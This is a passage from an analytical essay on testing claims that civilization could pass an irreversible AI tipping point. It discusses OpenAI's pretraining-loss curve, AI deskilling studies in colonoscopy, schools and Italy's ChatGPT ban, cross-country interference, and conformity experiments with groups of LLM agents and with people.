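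There are no earlier arrivals of AI on which to check such a method. In *Predicting tipping points*, the climate physicist Johannes Lohmann describes the same difficulty for human-caused climate change. He calls it a "zero-shot" prediction problem, a machine-learning term for attempting a task without having seen any examples of it. People who forecast earthquakes or market crashes can test their methods on past ones. Nobody can do that for the collapse of a modern ice sheet, so Lohmann thinks a very strong theory should be in place first. He doesn't expect the distant past to provide the missing test cases, because the indirect measurements that survive from it are uncertain. He would rather find small, recent, regional transitions to study.

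He also shows how much an analyst loses by having only one record. He simulated 10,000 runs of a system whose driver crosses its threshold quickly. Across all the runs together, the variance rises sharply before the system tips, but long after the driver has passed the threshold. In individual runs, the rise is much weaker, because the analyst first has to estimate and subtract the underlying trend, which also removes part of the signal.

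Even a genuine signal of slowing down doesn't show what comes next, because slowing down can precede a major shift or a minor one. Scientists need a detailed model of the system to tell which to expect, but the method's appeal was that it didn't need one, a problem Lohmann calls a catch-22.

Predicting a date is harder still. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 records from a linear model that cannot tip. They gave it a drifting average and noise that became more strongly correlated over time, as natural records often have. They then used the records to test three methods for predicting when a system will tip.

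A method that fits the equation of a tipping system directly gave a tipping date every time. A method that extrapolates the growing similarity between successive measurements gave one in about three-quarters of cases. The most careful method, which corrects for changing noise, still gave one about half the time, because it extends any slight upward slope, significant or not. All three methods assume that the system will tip, so they can only estimate when.

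Methods that forecast tipping from a single history also have trouble with systems that do tip. Their estimates go wrong if the driver does not keep rising in a straight line, or if measurements become more accurate over the years. Both problems would affect a forecast about AI, since capability has not risen in a straight line and most surveys of AI use are only a few years old. Ben-Yami and colleagues add that one series may represent a large system badly. They are discussing satellite images of the Amazon, but the same problem applies to using a test score to represent a civilization.

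### Evidence from traces

Geologists and palaeontologists study events that happened only once, and confirm some of them beyond reasonable doubt. The philosopher Carol Cleland explained how in papers from 2001 and 2002 that compare historical with experimental science. An experimenter typically takes one hypothesis and tests it repeatedly under controlled conditions. A historical scientist starts from puzzling traces, proposes several rival explanations, and looks for what Cleland calls a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explains much better than the others.

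Her best-known example is the asteroid that struck the Earth at the end of the dinosaur age. In many parts of the world, geologists found a thin layer of clay of the right age that was rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites. They also found quartz grains with damage that only a violent shock produces, and later a buried crater in Mexico. This evidence convinced geologists of the impact without anyone having to repeat it.

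Cleland's justification comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who noticed that events usually leave far more traces than anyone needs to infer that they happened. If a ball breaks a window, a few of the shards are enough to show that the window broke, so someone hiding the break would have to remove every shard. Before the ball lands, no comparably small set of facts guarantees that the window will break. A forecaster would have to know about everything that might interfere, such as a gust of wind or a passing dog.

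The method therefore does not extend to events that have not happened. If AI has already changed how firms hire, payrolls, job advertisements and company e-mails may contain evidence of the change. There are no such traces for the claim that hiring can never go back, because it concerns what will happen when people try to reverse the change.

Traces can sometimes support a prediction. A doctor who finds a lethal amount of poison in a patient's blood may say that the patient is past saving. The blood sample shows only the dose, and the doctor predicts the outcome from what happened to other patients. A claim that civilization has passed an AI tipping point can't be supported this way, because there are no other civilizations to compare ours with.

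Derek Turner, another philosopher, objects to Cleland that natural processes also destroy traces, so some questions about the past can never be answered. This is a practical worry with AI because people's unaided skills leave a usable trace only if somebody measures them while people still work unaided. A school that did not test its pupils' writing before 2022 cannot go back and do it.

### The loss curve that OpenAI published

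In November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a record of its models' *pretraining loss* in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). We can try the Börner–Dijkstra test on this record. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes AI companies will compare these figures and use them in shared safety standards.

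overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, these figures mean that the models gave the piece of text that actually came next a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then plotted the models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Nine months after the break, the old line would have dropped by 0.017 and the new one by 0.117, a difference of 0.10, which is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

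That gap is not yet a residual, because the null model relates a state to its driver, while METR's lines relate the loss to the date. Loss depends on computing power, data and the quality of the training methods, and any of these could have jumped in early 2026.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks this is what happened. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, according to gw, and once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and a backlog of unused computing power in quick succession. On this account, the driver jumped and the loss simply followed. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

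The earlier part of the curve somewhat supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but that GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. So OpenAI could already lower the loss by building a bigger model, without a feedback loop.

The curve may also be mismeasured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the way it cuts text into pieces, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made before 2026, making the old slope look too flat and the sevenfold ratio too high. The change came in 2024, so it would not explain why the loss fell so fast from 2026 on. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that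 the curve's whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen text.

Whether the change has persisted depends on what counts as the new regime. If it is a new level of loss, the transition is still under way, because OpenAI has an unreleased model with an even lower loss. If it is a steeper slope, the transition was the break in February and the new regime has lasted nine months, which may be long enough for the test. But the series has only 13 models, and the next release could easily shift a line fitted to the few released since February.

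The attribution to a feedback is the weakest part. The obvious candidate is AI helping to build better AI, but the loss figures don't measure how much of the research AI did. A similar break has happened before without that cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) looks at an index that combines many tests of capability and finds that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at its rival Anthropic in late 2025. People credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that write code, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up when they adopted the same training technique on a large scale, one later than the other.

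OpenAI could fill most of these gaps. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power went into each model, when the company trained it rather than when it went on sale, how much the methods improved for a fixed amount of computing power, and how much of that improvement came from AI. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also asks AI companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress, so that others can judge whether AI research might come to sustain its own acceleration.

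Even with all this, a pass would apply only to pretraining loss, because Börner and Dijkstra's definition concerns one state variable at a time. Pretraining loss does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR note on the opposite mismatch, in which OpenAI's loss has broken its trend while two capability indexes have not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer output. Testing whether AI's effect on the world has tipped would require a different series, such as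 one on wages or on what pupils can do unaided.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to OpenAI by Anthropic's chief science officer, provides a second loss curve, which also falls over time. If the two curves broke at different dates, and each break followed a known change inside that company, that would be better evidence about causes than either curve alone. However, the two companies read the same research and compete for the same staff, so the curves are not fully independent.

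## Countries, workplaces and past societies as partial replicates

A common reply to the one-civilization problem is that researchers can compare parts of civilization. They can compare OpenAI's loss curve with Anthropic's, or hospitals that use AI with hospitals that don't. They can compare Italy, which blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, with France, which did not. They can also compare past societies in the Americas and Eurasia, which rose and fell with almost no contact for most of history. A *partial replicate* is a part of civilization that researchers treat as a separate case, although it has links to the others.

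What a partial replicate can tell us about a point of no return depends on how strong those links are and on whether anyone removed the AI and kept measuring. Researchers have rarely removed the AI and kept measuring.

### What a comparison needs

A comparison between schools, firms or countries is sound if the units were alike before AI arrived, AI then reached them to different degrees, and what happens in one does not affect the others. Researchers can meet the first two conditions by choosing at random which schools get the AI, but the schools may still influence one another, which statisticians call *interference*. In the textbook example, half the children in a town get a measles vaccine. The other half then catch less measles too, so comparing the two halves understates the vaccine's effect.

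Interference is hard to avoid with AI. Most countries use models from the same few companies, so when a company changes a model, schools in Lima and Lisbon get the change on the same day. A country that keeps AI out of its offices still buys software and textbooks made with it elsewhere, and its firms still compete with foreign firms that use it. Education ministries copy one another's guidance. A country that gave up AI today would therefore not show us what a world without AI is like.

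Anthropologists have known a version of this difficulty since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a survey of marriage customs in about 350 societies and counted how often one custom occurred alongside another. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had arrived at their customs independently. If some had borrowed them from neighbours or inherited them from a common ancestor, Tylor had counted one case several times. This is now known as *Galton's problem*.

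Correlation between countries can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose researchers want to estimate the average effect of AI on schooling from 50 countries, and the results of any two countries have a correlation of 0.5 because they use the same models and copy the same policies. The average then carries as much information as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.5), or about two, independent countries would provide. Even a thousand countries would provide only about as much information as two independent ones. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) fits one model well to the maths scores of 15 countries, but all 15 were going online over the same two decades, so the good fit is weaker evidence than 15 independent successes would be.

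An influence that affects the units with AI and the units without it equally cancels out when researchers subtract one group from the other. Links between the groups distort the comparison when they carry the effect of AI itself into the group that is supposed to be without it.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for lost skill because doctors already keep count of what they find. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

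*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The detector then ran on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

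The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers AI and clinical reasoning, includes only one piece of direct evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI, a study of Polish colonoscopy centres. The study has a serious weakness because it includes no centre that went without AI throughout. Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture.

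When the AI was running, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% they had before AI was introduced. In earlier randomised trials, the same kind of software raised detection by about 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials overstated the AI's benefit because the doctors in the unassisted group had already lost some skill. They may be right, but detection would also fall both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

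Whatever caused the drop, the study does not test for hysteresis. The doctors kept using the AI on other days, so nobody measured what would happen if they stopped using it entirely.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did measure that. Between 2021 and 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

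| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI. In tipping-point terms, the driver rose and fell, and the state ended where it started. This is evidence against hysteresis, at least for this skill and this length of exposure.

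The evidence is weaker than the totals suggest, though. Nobody tested the Norwegian doctors without the AI during the middle phase, so their unaided skill may have dipped and recovered, or never dipped. Pedersen and colleagues lean towards a temporary dip, because the Polish doctors were still using AI when their unassisted detection rate fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. That inference relies on comparing results from different countries, AI products and measures of detection.

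The result is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues make the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection held steady after AI arrived. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes that study as reassuring.

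Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, which would deal with most of this. Half the doctors would use AI for some months and then stop, while the other half would work without it first and then start using it. Such trials normally assume that effects wear off, which Holland called causal transience, but here a lasting effect would be the result of interest. If doctors who had given up AI six months earlier still did worse than colleagues who had not yet started using it, the loss would have persisted after the AI use ended. The passage of time could not explain the difference, because it would be the same for both groups.

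### Exams without GPT-4

Schools are the other place where researchers have taken AI away and tested what people could do without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024) ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with a version of GPT-4 that resembled ChatGPT. Others used a version that the researchers had instructed to protect learning by giving hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

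During practice, students with the ordinary version of the AI did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version did 127% better. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had not had AI, while the hint-giving version largely avoided this drop.

This is a better comparison than the Polish one because the students without AI were in the same school system during the same weeks. Interference was still possible, since students talk to one another and ChatGPT was a free website, but it would most likely have made the groups more alike and the 17% too small.

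The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment did not measure recovery. The students who relied on GPT-4 learned less than the others, but the experiment did not show that anyone lost a skill they already had. Those students might have caught up within a month of ordinary lessons.

Researchers could easily find out by keeping AI away from both groups for a term and then retesting them. The difference in practice would be the single disturbance in what Schröder and colleagues call a test for non-recovery, and a gap that remained would be the first sign that the harm lasts after students stop using AI. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students who use AI skip the mental work through which they would have learned.

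### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Withdrawing AI from a whole country seems much closer to the real question. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April. Two teams of economists used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and collaborate on code.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used data on 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italians produced 6.4% less than similar users in the other two countries, but their output later returned to its earlier level. Italian novices produced 15.2% less and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban. That result is only weakly significant, but if it is real, it suggests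 that ChatGPT was helping people to learn, contrary to the usual worry.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users, but only over the first four working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. They found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think this may be because these users no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes.

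An earlier version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found a more dramatic effect. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of a software release halved for two business days and then returned to normal. Estimates of the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban have thus shown a fall, a rise and no change, depending on whom the researchers counted, what they counted and for how long, so natural experiments between countries may not settle a tipping claim.

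The ban also shows how interference works. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that within days, Italy saw a jump in use of the anonymous network Tor and in Google searches for virtual private networks, which let users appear to be in another country. Bonabi and colleagues checked for evasion by rerunning their analysis on the first week alone, assuming that few people would have found a way round the ban by then. The jump in searches makes that assumption doubtful.

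Some GitHub projects had both Italian and foreign contributors, so during the ban an Italian without ChatGPT might be fixing code that a French colleague had written with it. Italians who went back to asking other programmers for help on Stack Overflow found a forum that people all over the world had begun to leave for ChatGPT. The ban therefore could not return Italy to the internet of 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

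Italian output recovered with ChatGPT available again. A test for hysteresis would instead compare people's unaided work before they had AI with their unaided work after they gave it up. Both teams' data begin in 2023, when ChatGPT was already in use. The closest thing to a measurement of recovery without AI is Bonabi and colleagues' week-by-week estimate during the ban, when Italian output was below the comparison countries' by roughly 8%, 3%, 1% and 7%. The gap neither narrowed nor widened steadily.

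A fall in output does not show a loss of skill. A carpenter whose power saw breaks will make fewer tables that week, however good she is with a handsaw. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, so skills had little time to decay. Service outages are also natural experiments, but they usually last hours. They can show how much people rely on a tool, but very little about whether people could relearn to do without it.

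### Past societies as separate runs

Historians and archaeologists can study societies that lasted for centuries, some of which ended completely. Marten Scheffer, who co-wrote the 2003 review of regime shifts, has led two attempts to use these cases.

*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021) concerns farming societies in what is now the south-western United States. Archaeologists can use tree rings to date the timbers in Pueblo buildings, often to the year, so Scheffer and his colleagues could reconstruct how much people built each year over several centuries. During that time, people repeatedly abandoned settlements and changed how they lived. Before these upheavals, the building record shows the signs of critical slowing down. The researchers take this to mean that the societies had gradually become fragile, so that a shock such as a drought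 could trigger a transformation. They point to archaeological evidence of growing violence and inequality in the same periods.

Several upheavals are far better evidence than one, for the same reason that the 25 warmings recorded in the Greenland ice are. But the upheavals are not independent cases, because they happened one after another in the same region and climate, often to descendants of people who had lived through the previous one.

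In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer and colleagues analysed hundreds of premodern states using the statistical methods that doctors use to study patient survival. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. This supports the idea that states become less resilient with age, but it doesn't show that they have a tipping point, because ordinary wear would produce a similar curve.

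Galton's problem is severe here. One state often ended because its neighbour conquered it, so a single war could appear in the data as one state's end and another's success. New states also took over the officials, laws and enemies of old ones. Hundreds of endings therefore amount to far fewer independent trials. States on different continents were probably close to independent before long sea voyages, but that is no longer true, and none of these past societies had anything like AI.

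The endings of past societies were also less final than the word "collapse" suggests. In the late thirteenth century farmers left the Mesa Verde region altogether, but many survived because they could move south, and their descendants live in the Pueblos of New Mexico and Arizona today.

### From the part to the whole

If a country banned AI from its schools and ten years later its pupils wrote as well as pupils did in 2019, that would not show that the whole world could recover the same way. The country may have relied on teachers, textbooks and examiners from places that had never lost the skill, and that help would not be available if every country had lost it.

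The cubic equation needs only one more term to show this. Let each country obey

dx/dt = r + x − x³ + c(m − x)

where m is the average state of the other countries and c is the strength of the links, which pull each country towards that average. Suppose c is 0.3, one country has tipped into the upper state, and the other countries have r at 0 unless they also act. The table shows how far somebody must lower r in the tipped country before it returns to the lower state.

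| Situation of the tipped country | It returns once its r falls below |
|---|---|
| It has no links to other countries | −0.39 |
| It has links, and the others have not tipped | 0.07 |
| It has links, and the others have tipped but do nothing | −0.53 |
| It has links, and all have tipped and lower r together | −0.39 |

If the other countries have not tipped, the tipped country recovers at r = 0, though it would have stayed tipped forever on its own. A researcher who watched it recover might conclude that there was no hysteresis. But if every country had tipped, all of them would stay tipped at r = 0, because the average that pulls on each of them would be the tipped state. With many countries linked this strongly, the untipped countries can pull the others back only while fewer than about one in seven has tipped.

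A local failure to recover can also be too pessimistic a guide to what the whole world could do. In the table, when the others have tipped and do nothing, the country has to lower r to −0.53 to recover, further than if the whole world acted together. If a real country banned AI alone, its pupils might get round the ban, as Italians did, or its employers might still want people who worked as fast as their foreign rivals. Its failure would not prove that a worldwide ban would fail, although one would be much harder to arrange.

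A local collapse also does not show that a global one is under way. In *Reconciling global tipping point theories*, Dearing, Thompson and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard picture of a sudden jump fits uniform systems, such as a small, well-mixed lake. Patchy systems, such as dryland vegetation, tend to change in small steps as one patch after another collapses, and they recover more directly when the stress eases. They think most ecosystems and social-ecological systems may behave this way. They have not shown this for anything as large as civilization, but the mechanism is plausible.

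If five unlinked countries follow the original cubic equation, except that local conditions add −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 or 0.4 to r, they tip at about −0.02, 0.19, 0.39, 0.59 and 0.79 as r rises. The world average would show five modest steps spread over a wide range of r. After the first or second step, the countries still in the old state might be able to help those that had tipped.

This protection depends on the countries staying different, and AI may be making them more alike. If local conditions were identical, the five countries would tip at the same moment. Dearing and colleagues also warn that when systems interact, one that tips can put stress on the next and start a cascade. The links that bring outside help would then spread the damage. In the linked model at r = 0, the links would make the last country tip if all the others had.

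Researchers could measure now, before any collapse, how much countries differ in which AI systems they use, what their schools still teach without AI, and how many of their people can do a given task unaided. They could repeat the measurements in a few years. If the differences are shrinking quickly, one country's recovery would be weaker evidence that others could recover, because fewer places would be left that could help.

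## Analogue systems and what they can confirm

Countries and workplaces are poor replicates because AI's effects spread between them through their links to the rest of the world. Researchers can avoid those links by experimenting on a separate system that seems to work in the same way and is small enough to run many times, or to push past its tipping point and back. Ecologists did this when they grew floating and submerged plants in tanks to understand lakes. Such an *analogue system* can meet every test that civilization cannot, but researchers then have to show that what happened in the tank would also happen in the lake.

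### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran an experiment of this kind on groups of 50 AI agents. The agents in each group were copies of the same language model, and each held one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At each step a program picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own last answer, and the program renamed and reshuffled the agents every time. An agent's "opinion" was the phrase it returned when the program last asked.

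The state variable, m, is the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by 50. It is 1 when all agents hold the first opinion, −1 when all hold the second, and 0 when they are evenly split.

In the main example, the agents were copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B and the opinions were "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The researchers did 25 runs from each of seven starting mixtures. From an even split, the groups consistently moved to gender self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification (m = −0.8), nearly every group stayed with it. When 35 did (m = −0.4), some groups moved to gender self-identification and others to biological sex classification. Groups did not show two stable outcomes when Gemma agents chose between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", or when agents running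 Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, were given the gender question.

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent picked the first opinion at each value of m. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here tanh is a standard function that rises from −1 to 1, and β and h come from fitting the curve to the answers. *Conformity*, β, measures how strongly an agent's answer follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent answers at random. *Bias*, h, measures which way the model leans when the others are evenly divided. The researchers fitted the curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from abortion to pizza versus pasta, and it described almost all of them well.

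Physicists use the same formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another while an outside field pushes them all one way. They had long since worked out when such a system has two stable states. Conformity must be greater than 1, and the size of the bias must be less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh undoes tanh. The more an agent conforms, the stronger the bias that a hostile majority can override:

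| Conformity β | Two stable states if the bias is smaller than |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | never |
| 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.54 |

Requiring β to exceed 1 is another form of the loop-gain condition, because the next agent's expected answer changes by at most β times any change in the group's opinion.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 60% of the time. The group has stable states at m = 0.97 and m = −0.93, with an unstable threshold between them at −0.20. Once more than 30 of the 50 agents hold the second opinion, the group tends towards near-unanimous support for it. If h is 0.3 instead, the lower stable state does not exist and the group always returns to favoring the first opinion.

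De Marzo and colleagues then tested the boundary. For each model, they took 20 random pairs of opinions and ran ten groups per pair, starting with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model leaned against. Most groups that the formula placed in the bistable region kept that majority, and most of the others switched to the opinion the model favored. The researchers could therefore predict a whole group's behavior from the answers of single agents. The formula placed more than 60% of the opinion pairs in the bistable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Google's Gemini and about 30% for OpenAI's ChatGPT model.

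### Driving the agents there and back

The researchers also added extra agents whose opinion never changed, to act as a driver. They began with 30 fixed agents for one opinion, reduced the number to zero, increased it to 30 for the other opinion, and then reversed the sequence, letting the group settle at each step. On the gender question, the group showed hysteresis, switching sides at different points on the way out and on the way back.

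In another experiment, 35 fixed agents were added to a group of 50 ordinary agents and later removed, and the group kept its new opinion. On renewable energy, 225 fixed agents were added, more than four for every ordinary agent, and the group went back to its old opinion as soon as the fixed agents were removed.

De Marzo and colleagues call the lasting shift irreversible, but fixed agents on the other side can push the group back. In the group with β = 2 and h = 0.1, their equations imply that about 15 fixed agents are needed to overturn the opinion the model favours, and only about six to restore it.

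This system passes all four tests that Schröder and colleagues found in ecology: discontinuity, non-recovery, divergence and random divergence. It arguably also meets their rule about complete turnover, since an agent without memory is in effect a new individual each time the program queries it.

The choice of models limits what one can conclude, even about AI. The nine models were Llama 3.1, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. All came out in 2024 or 2025, and the companies have since released newer generations. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. A model that reasons before it answers might give more or less weight to a bare list of strangers' opinions. De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow because larger models tended to conform more, but when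 they compared two sizes of the same model, the effect was strong only for Qwen 2.5.

All five versions of the instructions produced the S-shaped curve, but β and h shifted enough with the wording that a pair of opinions could be bistable under one version and not under another. Bistability depends on the combination of model, topic and wording, so it makes no sense to ask whether "AI agents" in general have two stable states.

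This experiment is close to a direct test of claims about AI agents that read and answer one another online, but it is an analogue for claims about people. It is worth looking at how people behave in similar experiments before applying the result to them.

### Experiments on people who influence one another

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, faced a small version of the one-civilization problem. Some theories of why songs become hits imply that luck plays a large part. Testing this requires several runs of the same process, but in reality, they write, "only one such 'history' is ever observed".

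The researchers therefore created eight separate histories. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds" and showed them how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero. A second version listed the songs from most to least popular, which made the popularity signal stronger.

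In every world, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among people who could not see the counts. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The stronger signal increased both the gap and this variation. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

The experiment is a good reason to distrust explanations drawn from one history. Critics in different worlds could each have explained convincingly why their world's biggest hit had to succeed, even though the hits were different songs. The same could be true of accounts of why AI was bound to change schools the way it has. But the experiment doesn't show a tipping point, because the songs' success varied over a wide range without falling into two groups, and no threshold appeared.

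A follow-up experiment comes closer to testing for non-recovery. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity counts, so that 12,207 new participants saw the least popular songs presented as the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) offers a possible reason. Its reanalysis of the music market data found that the counts affected which songs people chose to try, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If that is right, the feedback affects attention more than taste. A false count can lead people to try a bad song, but they still judge it for themselves, so good songs can recover.

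People also respond differently to good news and bad. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 website comments, in which they gave some comments a single false up-vote and others a single false down-vote. The up-votes attracted more up-votes, while the down-votes attracted both more down-votes and more up-votes, which cancelled them out. De Marzo's agents had no such tendency to correct a negative signal. Apart from the model's bias, their curve is the same for a majority on either side.

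The human experiment most like theirs is reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random, showed each pair a picture of a face and asked both people to type a name for it. Pairs earned money if the two names matched and lost some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people working for them who always typed a different name.

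The ten groups formed five pairs, each with one group whose committed minority was less than 25% and one whose minority was 25% or more. Minorities of up to 21% failed, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. Every minority of 25% or more won over most of the others. In one pair, the successful minority had just one more person than the one that failed.

That is strong evidence of a threshold, though it comes from only ten groups, and nobody tested a minority between 21% and 25%. It is weaker evidence about persistence, because the committed minority stayed until the end. The new name would probably have survived if they had left, since anyone who went back to the old one would have lost money, but Centola and colleagues did not test this. De Marzo and colleagues did remove their fixed agents, so their chatbot experiment is better evidence about persistence.

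Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the threshold depends on how many past rounds people remember. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites estimates from 10% to 40%, and as low as 0.3% for changes in English and Spanish usage. The simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* came closer to Centola's result. Minorities under 19% produced no change before the simulation ended, and those over 25% produced change quickly. Between those sizes, the delay depended on how many people liked trying new things.

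Anyone who claims that society will tip once a quarter of people rely on AI is using a threshold from experiments in which people named faces for money. Someone would first have to show that the same threshold applies to relying on AI. In these experiments and simulations, the committed minority also never abandons its position, whereas people who use AI to write can stop.

### Black holes made of sound

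Philosophers of physics have debated in detail when an analogue can support a claim about a system that nobody can experiment on. Their main example is the black hole. In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint heat radiation. Radiation from the black holes astronomers can observe would be millions of times colder than the cosmic background radiation, so nobody can detect it.

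In 1981 the physicist William Unruh pointed out that a fluid moving faster than sound traps sound much as a black hole traps light. The same equations apply to both, and they predict that such a "dumb hole" emits faint sound. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported evidence of the effect in an ultracold gas. The question is whether this result is evidence about black holes.

Hawking's calculation relies on waves so short that the theory behind it should no longer apply. Unruh's calculation has the same weakness, because a fluid stops behaving like a smooth substance at the scale of atoms. If the predicted sound appears anyway, the very short waves may not matter in a fluid, and perhaps they don't matter in a black hole either.

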